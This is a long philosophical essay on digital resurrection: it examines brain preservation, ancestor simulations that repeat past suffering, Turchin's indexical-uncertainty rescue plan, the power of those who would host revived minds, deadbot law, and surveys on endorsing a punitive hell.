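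*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,007 people and found that moral approval of uploading was lowest among those who believed in a soul or afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of the self-selected respondents said they cared as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today.

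None of these surveys can settle who the revived person would be, and some respondents may have answered a different question from the one asked. *One—But Not the Same* warns that people read the phrase "same person" in opposing ways even after being told what numerical identity means. But *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports experiments in which people's judgments did not conflict from case to case and seemed to reflect a very minimal idea of what survival requires.

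### Which moral claims need an answer

The duty to repay ancestors and the case for repairing the harm of death both assume that the revived woman is Marta. Followers of Parfit could accept part of each even if she isn't, since they think continuity is what Marta had reason to want. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) considers a similar possibility, that uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it can't move us into a computer.

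Bernard Williams's example of Guy Fawkes bears on whether a revived person can justly be punished for what the dead person did. A man called Charlie loses his own memories and wakes with accurate memories of the life of Fawkes, who tried to blow up Parliament in 1605. Imprisoning Charlie for the plot seems outrageous, because he had no part in it. The evidence of guilt is no better for a program with the same memories, though it may seem easier to call the program Fawkes because it had no earlier life as someone else.

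Some philosophers think that responsibility doesn't require identity. Gurba (2023) argues against this view in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, attributing it to Olson and David Shoemaker, who allow that responsibility may follow psychological continuity instead. If Olson and Shoemaker are right, a court could punish a scanned murderer without deciding whether he is the original. It still couldn't justly punish a random match, who inherited nothing from the murderer, or a rebuild whose memory of the crime came from the AI. In a study led by the psychologist John Protzko, described in UC Santa Barbara's *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?*, people disagreed about whether obligations such as debts follow a mind that leaves its body.

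The suffering of whoever wakes in a simulated hell matters whether she is Marta, something like a relative, or a stranger, so people can object to the hell for her sake without a theory of identity. Defending it as deserved punishment requires such a theory, or at least a theory of responsibility.

This difference also affects whether Marta should preserve her brain. Let *q* be the chance that the woman who wakes is Marta. If Marta cares only about herself, *q* reduces the expected gain from good revivals and the expected loss from traps in the same proportion. But suppose she also cares about a stranger who might suffer in her place, and sees no value in creating a happy stranger. Then *q* reduces only the gain, and the earlier formula becomes

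*V* = *qgG* − *bB* − *c*

In the earlier example, good revivals added an expected 39 years and a century of torment subtracted an expected 1 year. Before costs, preservation is still worthwhile if *q* is above 1/39, or about 2.6%. With 50,000 years of depression, the expected loss is 50 years, so preservation is not worthwhile even if Marta is certain that she would be the one to wake.

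## Whether recreating the past repeats its suffering

Those figures cover only the suffering that might come after Marta wakes. If her revivers recover her mind by re-running her life, the simulated woman also has to bury her mother, lose her husband and go through her last illness, because those events shaped her mind. Turchin accepts that anyone who wants an exact immortal copy of themselves must go through all the suffering of their life again, and he doubts that everyone would agree to it, even with paradise to follow.

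Other methods avoid the problem. Scanning Marta's preserved brain copies the results of her life without replaying it, and so does adjusting a general model of a mind until it fits her letters. But neither method works for most of the dead, who left no preserved brain or letters.

### A rough count

Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born so far. According to Our World in Data, around half of all children in pre-modern societies died before the end of puberty. The table combines these figures for three starting dates. The row for 3000 BC assumes steady growth between the bureau's benchmark dates, which gives about 18 billion births before that year.

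| Simulation starts | Births it repeats | Child deaths it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| With the first humans | 117 billion | at least 51 billion |
| 3000 BC | 99 billion | at least 42 billion |
| 1900 | 12.5 billion | fewer than 6 billion |

The first two rows include only the deaths of children born before 1850. The last row is an upper limit, because child mortality fell well below half during the twentieth century.

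Parents suffer these deaths too. If half of all children die and the population stays level, the average couple has about four children, raises two to adulthood and buries two. Even in nineteenth-century Sweden, where roughly one child in four died, Our World in Data finds that most parents lost a child.

The totals are uncertain. The bureau assumes 80 births a year per 1,000 people until 1 CE, which in a stable population means an average life of 1,000/80 = 12.5 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) argues that this is far too low. If people lived twice as long on average, the same population would have needed half as many births, and the 55 billion births before 1 CE would fall to about 27 billion. The bureau thinks its method may undercount births instead. Either way, a full re-run would repeat tens of billions of early deaths.

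Recreating the past might repeat some of its suffering more than once. An AI that re-runs each stretch of history until the result matches a known fact would run a typical stretch about twice. The people in the discarded versions would suffer too, and they would get no afterlife in return unless the AI also saved their minds.

### Leaving out the worst pain

Turchin's main remedy is to switch off experience when pain passes a threshold, and then write the pain's approximate effects into the sufferer's mind. He would set the threshold at a level most people never reach, such as the pain of burning to death, so that the gaps in experience would not affect most people's identities. In *Back to the Future*, he defines unbearable pain as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would make suicide a rational choice. Terminal cancer might meet this definition, though a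 night of toothache does not.

Leaving out suffering works best for pain at the very end of life. Suppose a man died in a house fire in 1850. His last minutes could not affect any later part of his life, so the AI can save his mind before the smoke reaches him and lose almost nothing. Everybody dies, so doing the same for others could prevent a great deal of agony. A woman who survived the fire with burns is a harder case. Her weeks of pain may have made her devout, or fearful, or harsh with her children, and the AI has to work out which without simulating those weeks.

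A high threshold would also leave most ordinary misery in place. Few grieving parents would meet the test of rational suicide, so they would grieve again. If the AI lowered the threshold to spare them, it would have to cut from the middle of their lives months or years in which they also worked, quarrelled and brought up their other children.

When the AI can't work out how pain affected someone, Turchin would let it choose at random. His example is a person with a toothache who must decide the next day whether to pay for an implant. If no record shows the decision, the AI could simulate the painful night, or skip it and flip a quantum coin. If a life contains twenty such nights, each with two equally likely outcomes, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If the AI knows that nine people in ten would choose the implant, and guesses accordingly,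 the chance rises to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Many wrong guesses would be harmless, since a man with the wrong tooth is still recognisably himself. But the nights that change a person's life are often the worst ones, and the AI has most reason to skip those and guess instead, even though mistakes about them matter most.

The remaining remedy is mindless stand-ins, which Turchin proposes for people who left almost no trace or refused revival. The revivers could even give every person a separate run in which everyone else is a stand-in. In *Innocence Lost*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) calls this an individual simulation, in contrast to a communal one that many minds share. Marta would then grieve for a mother who had felt nothing. But to be revived, her mother would need her own run, in which she would suffer griefs and a final illness. Total suffering would hardly fall, and Turchin would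 lose the efficiency that made him want to simulate everybody together.

Using an unconscious stand-in for the girl who starved in 1877 throughout her life would spare her from starving again, but it would leave nobody to revive in the afterlife. The best compromise is probably to run her mind until the hunger becomes severe, save it, and have a stand-in act out her last weeks in front of her family. This could spare billions of children from reliving their deaths, but their parents would still grieve.

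Even a stand-in might have interests of its own. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre raises the question of what moral status a computer mind would have if it were self-conscious and intellectually sophisticated but had no experiences. Standard theories don't settle the question because they are based on healthy adults, who have both self-consciousness and experiences. A stand-in for Marta's husband would be more worrying than one for a dying four-year-old, because the child's stand-in could be fairly simple.

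### Whether skipping pain makes the simulation pointless

Turchin raises the objection that if an AI can predict someone's later state of mind without simulating the time in between, the simulation is unnecessary.

The objection seems right for exact predictions, but such predictions may be impossible. Dainton suggests in *Natural evil* that a maker who isn't all-knowing may be able to learn how a complex world will develop only by building it and watching. The same may be true of a brain. If so, calculating precisely what a night of pain did to Marta requires going through every step of that night, and if computational functionalism is correct, doing so would recreate her pain.

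Approximate predictions are easier, but they don't make the simulation useless. An AI that starts with Marta's complete mind on a Monday might estimate how she will feel on Tuesday, yet be unable to derive her mind at eighty from her DNA and a box of letters. It could simulate most of her life and skip parts of it.

The objection rules out a re-run that is both exact and painless. It also makes the simulation harder to justify as prediction improves. Suppose the AI could skip a month of Marta's grief and still get her later character almost right. Running that month anyway would make her grieve just to correct a few small errors, and she might well prefer to accept the errors and avoid the grief.

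### Whether pain counts again when it is repeated

An exact re-run of past suffering adds new suffering if two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than share one. Bostrom (2006) defends this view, which he calls Duplication, in *Quantity of experience*. On the opposing view, which he calls Unification, the re-run adds no suffering because it only repeats an experience that has already happened.

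Bostrom's ethical argument concerns someone considering whether to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection to making it. This is hard to believe, and even harder if the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely. Every possible human brain state would then already occur somewhere, so nobody could ever cause a new pain or pleasure.

Bostrom also thinks Unification would undermine science. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. We can trust our reading because correct readings are far more common than mistaken ones. But if identical experiences merged into one, each possible experience would count only once, and correct readings would no longer be the majority.

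Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In Zuboff's thought experiment, two identical brains lie at opposite ends of a table, and a surgeon swaps matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would never seem to cross the table, yet you would end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about where a person is, and that there could still be two streams of experience throughout.

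On a mailing list in 2008, a contributor named Bruno dismissed Bostrom's ethical argument as "wishful thinking". Bruno thought that ethics would still matter in a universe containing every experience, because some experiences are rarer than others. The complaint is partly fair, since Unification could be true even if we dislike its consequences. But if it matters how common an agony is, then running it again makes things worse, as Duplication also implies.

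Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* reaches a similar result with a test under which two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. The simulated Marta at her mother's funeral can't tell that another Marta stood there centuries earlier, so by this test her grief counts as much as the first Marta's.

Unification would in any case do little to help the revivers, because it excuses only exact repetition and their simulation would be full of guesses. If a simulated woman's childhood differs slightly from the original's, her grief will differ slightly too, and that grief may never have existed before. In an infinite universe it would already exist, but so would the suffering in any simulated hell, so Unification would also excuse building one.

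Bostrom also raises the possibility that the amount of an experience can be a fraction. If each part of a computer follows its rules with a probability of 99%, and by luck the computer gets every step right, he argues that it might produce only, say, 0.85 of a mind, even though that mind would feel no different. Simulators couldn't rely on this to reduce suffering, because the chance of getting just 1,000 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and simulating a brain takes vastly more steps.

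### The ethics of simulating ancestors

A re-run that adds a second lifetime of pain also adds a second lifetime of pleasure, and Dainton thinks this may be enough to justify it. History contains immense happiness as well as immense misery, and most people are glad to have existed. He asks whether it might be wrong not to create simulated people if they would feel the same. The commenter MakoYass, whom Turchin quotes, thought most lives in history were "pretty miserable". Dainton's evidence that people are glad to have existed comes from those who lived long enough to form an opinion, whereas nearly half the people in a simulation of the last five thousand years would die as children.

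Even if a life is worth living, someone may wrong the person who lives it. In *Natural evil*, Dainton suggests that believers in God could explain earthquakes and diseases by supposing that we live in a simulation, because its programmers would then be to blame for them. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, Crummett (2020) notes that these programmers may have acted from malice or recklessness, since they must have known that their subjects might be conscious. Turchin's revivers would have even less excuse, because they need their subjects to be conscious. They could feed the girl who starves in the re-run of 1877, but they choose not to because feeding her would make the re-run less accurate.

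The revivers could compare this to a painful operation that saves a child's life. The girl whose mind they save is the same one who wakes in the afterlife, so she benefits whether or not she is the original. But if she isn't the original, the hunger served no purpose, because the revivers could have given a happy life to a new child without starving anyone.

Dainton gives little weight to the complaint that simulated lives are worth less than real ones, at least when the simulated people make their own choices. He contrasts such lives with passive simulations, in which a program fixes every decision in advance. Turchin's AI steers people towards recorded outcomes, so his simulation would be partly passive.

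Dainton takes deception more seriously. An ancestor simulation would deceive billions of people for thousands of subjective years. But a tired 22nd-century worker who chooses to spend two days believing that she lives during the Napoleonic wars deceives only herself, and he sees nothing wrong with that. In his later paper, he is less critical even of long simulations. People who share a simulated world can all see the same table across the room, so there are good reasons to say they are right to believe they live in a world.

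The example of the tired worker suggests asking people before they die whether they would relive their lives. Marta could answer in her instructions and specify the level of pain at which the AI should spare her. But she can't consent for everyone else in her simulated town.

Future societies may refuse to run simulations of the past. Bostrom has speculated that advanced civilisations might prohibit them because of the suffering, though he doubted that the case is clear. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013) argues that there are good ethical and scientific reasons for a ban. HedWeb's *Objections* discusses the philosopher David Pearce's claim that once people have abolished the biological basis of suffering, it is "inconceivable" that anyone would recreate it. Such a society could revive only people whose minds it could recover without re-running their pain.

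There are selfish reasons for a ban too. Dainton considers whether people might outlaw lifelike simulations to be more confident that they aren't living in one, but he doubts that any ban could last. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, warns that if civilisations like ours run many ancestor simulations, we are probably in one ourselves, and its operators could switch it off.

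### Curing suffering by copying it

Copying minds could repeat the suffering of the past, but Turchin hopes it could also relieve that suffering. He once heard the screams of a girl trapped in a burning flat with barred windows, and he wonders whether anyone could still help people like her.

His plan relies on indexical uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several copies you are. Suppose somebody makes 100 copies of a man and puts each in a box, 99 of them red on the outside and one green. If each copy reasons as though he had been picked at random from the whole group, a rule called the self-sampling assumption, he should be 99% sure that his box is red. Turchin would use the same reasoning to move someone out of agony. The original version, in *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, goes as follows:

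1. A person is in agony at a certain moment, in a place that no rescuer can reach.
2. A benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of that moment, including the agony.
3. The sufferer can't tell which of the 1,001 she is, so she concludes that she is almost certainly one of the AI's copies.
4. The AI continues each copy into moments with less and less pain, and then into a happy life.
5. If the original's torment continues, the AI repeats the process for her next moment.

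The AI doesn't know who has suffered, so it would have to generate possible minds at random and share the work with AIs in other universes.

The plan needs at least five things to be true. Everything possible must exist somewhere. A later moment must belong to the same person if it has the right memories, even without a causal link. A person's chance of being in a given place must depend on the number of copies there. The self-sampling assumption must be sound, and benevolent AIs must greatly outnumber cruel ones. Turchin thinks a sufferer could still give the plan a 10–50% chance of working, which he compares favourably with many cancer treatments. If the five assumptions are independent, each needs a probability of about 63% for the chance that all are true to reach even 10%.

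Readers of the original post objected that the plan would multiply the suffering it was meant to relieve. Turchin had admitted that it would create 1,000 times as much suffering, but proposed discounting very short pains, arguing that a tenth of a second of agony is bearable. One commenter replied that it is a tenth as bad as a full second. To save effort, Turchin would rescue only one moment about every two seconds, or about 1,800 moments in an hour of agony. With 1,000 copies per rescue and a tenth of a second of pain per copy, the AI would add 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours, of agony to the original hour.

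Turchin accepted the objection and revised the plan so that the AI creates only the moment after the agony, when the person remembers the pain but no longer feels it. If a woman is dying of cancer at midnight, the AI makes 1,000 copies of her as she would be one second later and tells them they are cured. Turchin also suggests copying the moment before the pain begins, which might keep someone from entering a hell but would be less useful to anyone already deep inside one.

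The revised plan leaves the total amount of agony unchanged. If a torturer's machine runs for an hour, the person in it still feels every second. Turchin calculates that if the AI makes one copy per second, she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being in the machine after ten seconds. But somebody is still there, and if she knows about the plan, she has expected relief ten times without getting it.

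For this reason, one commenter called the plan "an algorithmic trick without ethical value" and said that an AI might as well create happy people who had never suffered. Turchin answered that being saved from agony would be the happiest moment of anyone's life. The commenter replied that an AI could give a new person the same feeling by making them believe they had just been rescued. The plan has a distinct benefit only if the rescued copy is a continuation of the person who suffered, rather than a new person with memories of the suffering.

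Turchin notes that giving a dying person a next moment is the same as resurrecting her, so one technology would do both. Under his assumptions, the girl in the fire would wake up outside it, but she would still have lived through her minutes in the fire.

### Rescuers and torturers

A cruel AI could use the same method to pull people out of paradise. If rescuers run *R* copies of someone's next moment and torturers run *T*, the person's chance of torment is *T*/(*R* + *T*). Turchin expects rescuers to win because he assumes they have millions of times more resources. He also thinks torturers in different universes couldn't secretly agree on a victim. They can't communicate, so each would have to predict the others' choice, and the rescuers could predict it too.

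Turchin concedes that a single torturer might still succeed by using all its computing power on one victim chosen at random. Suppose there are a billion possible minds, the rescuers have a million units of computing power, and the torturer has one. The rescuers don't know whom to protect, so they give each mind an equal 0.001 units. If the torturer also spreads its power evenly, everyone's chance of torment is about one in a million. If it concentrates on one person, that person's chance is 1/1.001, or 99.9%. Turchin leaves it to future AIs to work out how the rescuers should respond.

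It is also unclear how to quantify the suffering. Turchin suggests that a mind running on more energy might have more measure, because one could imagine dividing it into several weaker minds running side by side. Bostrom considers almost the same case, in which someone imagines a line splitting a computer's thick wires down the middle. He argues that the imaginary line changes nothing, and that a second mind appears only when insulation lets the two halves work independently. If he is right, running the same mind on more energy adds neither to the harm a torturer does nor to the good a rescuer does.

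Turchin also warns that winning the contest might take almost all the resources of the observable universe, which could otherwise support happier new people or alien civilisations that haven't yet appeared. A mistake in the plan could create the torment it was meant to prevent. He therefore thinks nobody should make an AI carry out the plan until the AI is superintelligent, has proved benevolent, and can judge for itself whether the plan is good.

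## Who would control the revived, and how they would live

Turchin would trust his rescue plan only to a superintelligent AI that had proved benevolent. Reviving one person might take much less than a superintelligence, so Marta could wake on a machine that belongs to a company, a government or her own grandchildren, and whoever runs that machine would be her host.

### What a host could do

Marta's host could copy her, rewrite her memories or pause her for a century without her noticing. Doctors can't do any of this to a patient on a ventilator, even though she also depends on other people and their electricity. The host could also delete Marta or decide whom she meets.

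The host would also set the speed at which her mind runs, partly on the basis of cost, because a faster mind uses more power. Suppose Marta left a fund of $1 million that earns 2% a year after inflation, and running her at normal speed costs $40,000 a year. The money would run out after 35 years. If half speed costs half as much, the interest would pay for her indefinitely. She would experience only 17.5 years in the first 35, but after 70 years she would have experienced more than she could have at full speed. A host could also slow her down just to save money, and she would find out only by comparing clocks with someone outside.

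Saved copies would make it hard to judge how much a revived person's consent meant. Suppose Marta, who has been revived, would agree to some request only one time in twenty, depending on the wording and her mood. The host could save her mind, ask, and restore the saved version whenever she refused, so that if she eventually agreed, she would remember only one request. After fifty attempts, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

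A revived person would also have trouble checking what her host told her. In *Some Thoughts on "Coming Back"*, an essay in the magazine of the cryonics provider Alcor, Perry imagines a woman named Kirsten who wakes in a virtual copy of her home town. Most of the shoppers she sees have no minds. When she asks how to see the material world outside, her guide suggests a planetarium. But the same computer supplies the planetarium's images, so she can't use them to check whether the guide is honest.

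### Who the host might be

Marta's daughter would probably be an affectionate host, though she might want her mother to stay exactly as she remembers her. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes how the Nanjing company Super Brain built an avatar of a girl who died at nine. Her parents type in imagined schooling, hobbies and milestones, and the system generates the life she never had. The avatar presumably feels nothing, but if a conscious child were in its place, her parents could decide her future in the same way.

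Most of these families use the technology only on holidays, birthdays and anniversaries. If Marta's family ran her for two hours on six such days a year, she would live through one day every two years. These occasions would seem to her to follow one another without a break, and by the time she had lived through two weeks, her daughter would be 28 years older.

A company would want to please its paying customers, who might be Marta's relatives instead of Marta. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, imagine a firm that builds a digital copy of someone's grandfather without asking anyone, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. They also worry about imitations that push products on the bereaved. Companies may also have their own uses for the dead. The Chinese technology company SenseTime produced a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, which gave a speech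 months after he died.

A government might want to revive people as witnesses, workers or national heroes. Super Brain's founder, Zhang Zewei, already offers free reconstructions of fallen soldiers to pass on what he calls "spiritual and cultural inheritance". A soldier revived for public celebrations would embarrass the government if he said his war had been a mistake. But only governments could give Marta enforceable rights against her other possible hosts.

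A religious body might be more dependable over centuries, since some churches have outlasted nearly every company. If it revived people out of religious duty, it would probably want them to share its beliefs, and Marta would find it hard to leave a faith whose church owned her world.

A charity would have the best motive, but it would still have to choose between reviving more people and giving a decent life to those it had already revived. It might also expect something back. Kirsten's guide assures her that she won't owe "any trillion-dollar debt", then adds that her revivers have hopes and expectations for the people they help.

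A charity seems the safest of these hosts. But its leaders and finances would change over three hundred years, so Marta would need a way to move elsewhere. Even moving would protect her only if the old host deleted its copy, and neither she nor the new host could easily prove that it had.

### Waking up alone and legally dead

Perry's story also includes James Bedford, a real psychologist who in 1967 became the first person placed in long-term frozen storage. In the story he wakes to find that none of his family chose preservation. Mindless avatars of some of them help at first, but they become painful once he admits that they aren't the people he misses. He eventually becomes a counsellor to other revived people. While he trains, the authorities who run the virtual world pause some revivals without giving the people affected any say.

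Bedford is lucky that his old profession is still useful. Marta would know as little about the world of 2400 as a teacher from the 1650s would know about ours, and she might need years of study before she could teach anything except perhaps what life was like in 2026. If her memory had gaps, she would also have to ask her revivers, who would have read her letters, about her own past. A dishonest host could tell her that she had once promised to work for it.

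Kirsten gets a house, a car and unlimited spending money, but a less generous host might charge the people it revives. Although Marta never agreed to a price, hospitals in some countries charge patients for saving them while they were unconscious, and revivers could justify charging her in the same way. If she had to work off the debt for a host that set both her wages and the speed at which her mind ran, the host could make the debt last as long as it liked.

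A revived person would still be legally dead. Their heirs would have inherited their property, and any marriage would have ended. Until a court or legislature recognised them as a person, they couldn't own money, hire a lawyer or sue their host, the operator of the computers they run on. Someone would have to act for them, and the host would be the obvious candidate.

Legal recognition would bring its own problems. If a court decided that the revived Marta was the same person who had died, she might have a claim to property that her descendants had held for centuries. If it decided that she was someone new, she might lose the trust fund that the original Marta had left for her own care. If there were two copies of her, they would have equal claims to all of it.

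### Waking in the heaven they expected

Turchin notes that most people do not expect immortality to mean living their life again and then appearing in a completely different world. His simulated afterlife would therefore match their religion at first, and they would then learn the truth through gradual lessons, which he compares to being at school again.

This would be a well-meant lie. Families already tell similar lies with deadbots. City News Service reports that an elderly woman in China talks to her son on a tablet without knowing that he died in a car accident a year earlier. Zhang started his business after a family used simulated video calls to hide a man's death from his elderly mother, and he says she regained the will to carry on. Zhang sells the service, so his account is weak evidence that such lies are good for people. But it does show that relatives are willing to decide for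 someone else that she is better off not knowing.

Turchin's lie has two advantages over theirs. It is meant to be temporary, and it hides mostly good news, because the person really is alive again. But until it ended, a medieval farmer who believed he was in heaven would pray to whatever the AI presented as God. He might also accept changes to his mind because an angel recommended them, which should not count as consent.

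Some expectations would also be impossible or cruel to satisfy. A husband and wife may have expected different heavens. A woman may have died convinced that she was damned, and a kind AI would have to refuse her the afterlife she expected. Believers who expected to be with God would get an imitation, which many of them would consider blasphemous.

The revived might not believe the lesson that follows the lie either. Someone who has just learned that the angels were software has good reason to wonder whether the "real life" she is now told about is staged too. She might also conclude that her religion was false, although revival wouldn't show that, since she could equally well believe that her revivers had taken her out of heaven.

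Kirsten's awakening is gentler than the one Turchin fears and involves no such lie. She opens her eyes in a familiar-looking hospital room, and a friendly man explains that she was preserved and has been revived. The farmer could wake in a familiar village and be told, "You died, and people who came after you have brought you back." That is true, and he could understand it without knowing what a computer is. Spitale and Germani think that a mourner's use of a deadbot depends heavily on whether she remains aware that it is artificial. The same test seems right here, because the copied village doesn't deceive the farmer if he knows it is a copy.

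A short delay might still be kind. Doctors sometimes wait until an injured man is stable before telling him that his wife died in the crash, but they don't wait for years or have someone impersonate her. The longer the revivers waited, the more they would benefit from the deception, since people who believe their hosts are gods are easy to govern. A religious host might put off the explanation forever.

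### Who controls deadbots today

Deadbots show who makes the decisions when a company imitates the dead, though they can't show how revived people would feel. Usually the dead person hasn't agreed to this. Spitale and Germani cite a proposal for "mutual consent", under which both the person, while alive, and the mourner must agree. In practice, many services let users upload any chat logs they have. When fans made an avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents objected that nobody had asked their permission.

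The living also pay for the avatars. On Chinese shopping sites, animating a photograph costs about 20 yuan ($3) and adding a cloned voice costs about 100 yuan. Super Brain's interactive models cost from 1,000 to 10,000 yuan. Whoever pays can normally stop paying, which would matter much more if the avatar were conscious.

The customer may not be in control either. Joshua Barbeau used the website Project December to talk to an imitation of his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. The website relied on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and OpenAI temporarily cut off its access over concerns about imitating real people without their consent. Project December later moved to its own models. Marta's host might likewise rent its computers from a company she had never heard of and that owed her nothing.

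In the United States, privacy rights generally end at death, so most protection comes from state laws that treat a person's likeness as property. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes a 2020 New York law that covers computer-generated performances of people who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument. A 2022 Louisiana law allows objections to commercial uses of a person's identity, including digital replicas, for fifty years after death. New York expanded its protection on 11 December 2025, with exceptions for satire and commentary, according to Debevoise's *New York Enacts Landmark AI & Right of Publicity Laws* (2025). These laws deal mainly with performers and commerce, so they probably wouldn't stop Marta's daughter from making a private chatbot of a retired schoolteacher.

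The European Union's data protection regulation excludes the dead and leaves member states to make their own rules. De Negri (2026) examines whether those rules, together with privacy and copyright law, can deal with digital resurrection.

China has addressed the practice more directly. On 7 September 2026 its highest court issued guidelines on AI disputes, under which surviving relatives can claim damages if an unauthorised likeness of a dead person harms that person's name, image or reputation (Newsgd, *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*). Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidelines create no new law but carry considerable weight with judges. Draft Chinese rules on digital humans would also make companies delete personal data when someone withdraws consent, which the dead can't do. The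 consultation on the draft closed in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*.

American and Chinese law both rely on heirs or relatives to protect the dead. This works against strangers, but if the relatives commission the imitation themselves, hardly anyone is left to object. Relying on heirs would also cause problems if the dead were revived. If Marta had been a singer in New York, her heirs might own rights to her voice, and the revived Marta might need their permission to perform.

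### The dead man's statement in court

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed his killer. She had written the words herself. The judge said he loved the video and gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, the maximum and more than the prosecution had requested.

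Wales had wanted the maximum sentence, but she says in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) that she kept her anger out of the script and avoided anything she wasn't sure her brother would have said. She says she did not have him forgive Horcasitas, because she didn't know whether he would have. But *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the avatar did forgive him, and the judge spoke of its "obvious forgiveness". So a relative could choose every word carefully and still not control what listeners thought the dead man had said.

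On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), the court accepted the genuine recordings in the video. It objected that the rest presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim, and that telling the judge about the AI didn't fix this. Wales expects to read the same script aloud at the resentencing, where everyone will know the words are hers.

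A revived Marta could write her own statement, but a court would have similar grounds for doubting it if her host could edit her, or keep restoring her until she gave the answer the host wanted. The same doubt would apply if she told a visiting inspector that she was happy. The inspector would need to see the host's records of every edit and restart, and have some way to know they were complete.

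### What Marta could arrange before she dies

After making her brother's video, Wales recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing in her closet, in case her family needs clear audio of her voice (OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025)). Marta could do the same and add written instructions for how the recording may be used. She might accept a chatbot for her daughter but not for advertisers, or allow a full revival but no second copy. She could also ask her revivers to tell her the truth on the first day, run her at normal speed when her daughter is there, and let her stop if she wants to.

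Spitale and Germani recommend many of these things for deadbots, including consent before death, restricted purposes and a family member or estate in charge. They also want deadbots to have as little autonomy as possible. That rule is sensible for an imitation but would be wrong for a conscious Marta, who would need to be able to refuse, complain and leave.

The trust that guards her brain could also pay for her new life, as long as the trustee doesn't work for the host. It should cover any conscious being made from her brain or records, so that the money doesn't depend on whether a judge thinks that being is her. Its terms should also set out what happens if there are two such beings.

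A revived person whose mind exists as a file could divide control over it. Cryptographers can split a file into three pieces so that any two restore it and one alone reveals nothing. Suppose she stores each piece with a different company, and each company independently has a 5% chance of losing its piece and a 2% chance of misusing it. She would lose the file only if at least two companies lost their pieces, a chance of about 0.7%. Misuse would require at least two dishonest companies, a chance of about 0.1%.

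| Arrangement | Chance that the file is lost | Chance that someone can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One company holds the file | 5% | 2% |
| Three companies each hold a full copy | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Three companies each hold one piece | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Keeping full copies protects the file best against loss but leaves it most exposed to misuse. Splitting the file reduces both risks, but three companies in one country are not really independent, because one government could seize all the pieces. Splitting doesn't protect a physical brain, so for that Marta would have to rely on her trustee or an order to destroy it.

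Her instructions would have limits too. An article that News Arena India republished from The Conversation points out that people who consent to a digital twin can't anticipate how new technology will change the use of their data, and that they are bound by whatever contract they sign. Marta could forbid the uses she has thought of, and a trustee could try to apply the same principles to later ones, as long as the courts still recognised the trust. But to run her, somebody would have to put the pieces of the file together on a machine, and the machine's owner could then make a complete copy of her.

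## How likely anyone is to build a simulated hell

Someone who owned a complete copy of Marta could run it in a simulated world full of pain. That person would have to want a hell, have the technology to build one, and hold enough power that nobody stopped them. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* divides the causes of s-risks in much the same way, into how much control agents have over the long-term future and how much of that control belongs to those who know how to create suffering on a vast scale or would prefer to. The wish for a hell is the easiest part to study today, because researchers can ask people about it.

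### What people say about creating a hell

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the answers of 1,084. They kept only respondents who passed two attention checks, gave a plausible age and said that they had answered honestly. Respondents also estimated what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, a little later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. The researchers dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

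The main question was whether, in a world without a hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". To count as endorsing this, respondents had to agree and meet two other conditions. They had to choose "Forever", the last of eleven options, when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and say that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves such pain forever. The researchers also tried two other statements in place of the one about creating a hell. The table gives the share of respondents who met all three conditions.

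| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there were no hell, we should create one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the 1,084 respondents thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves eternal pain, and a quarter said at least 7%. Religion doesn't fully explain this, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

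### How far to trust the answers

Many respondents contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% agreed that we should create a hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. Althaus, Harris and colleagues suggest that some people may have wanted hell as a deterrent. They also call Pakistan their least reliable sample, because only 13% of the people surveyed there passed the filters.

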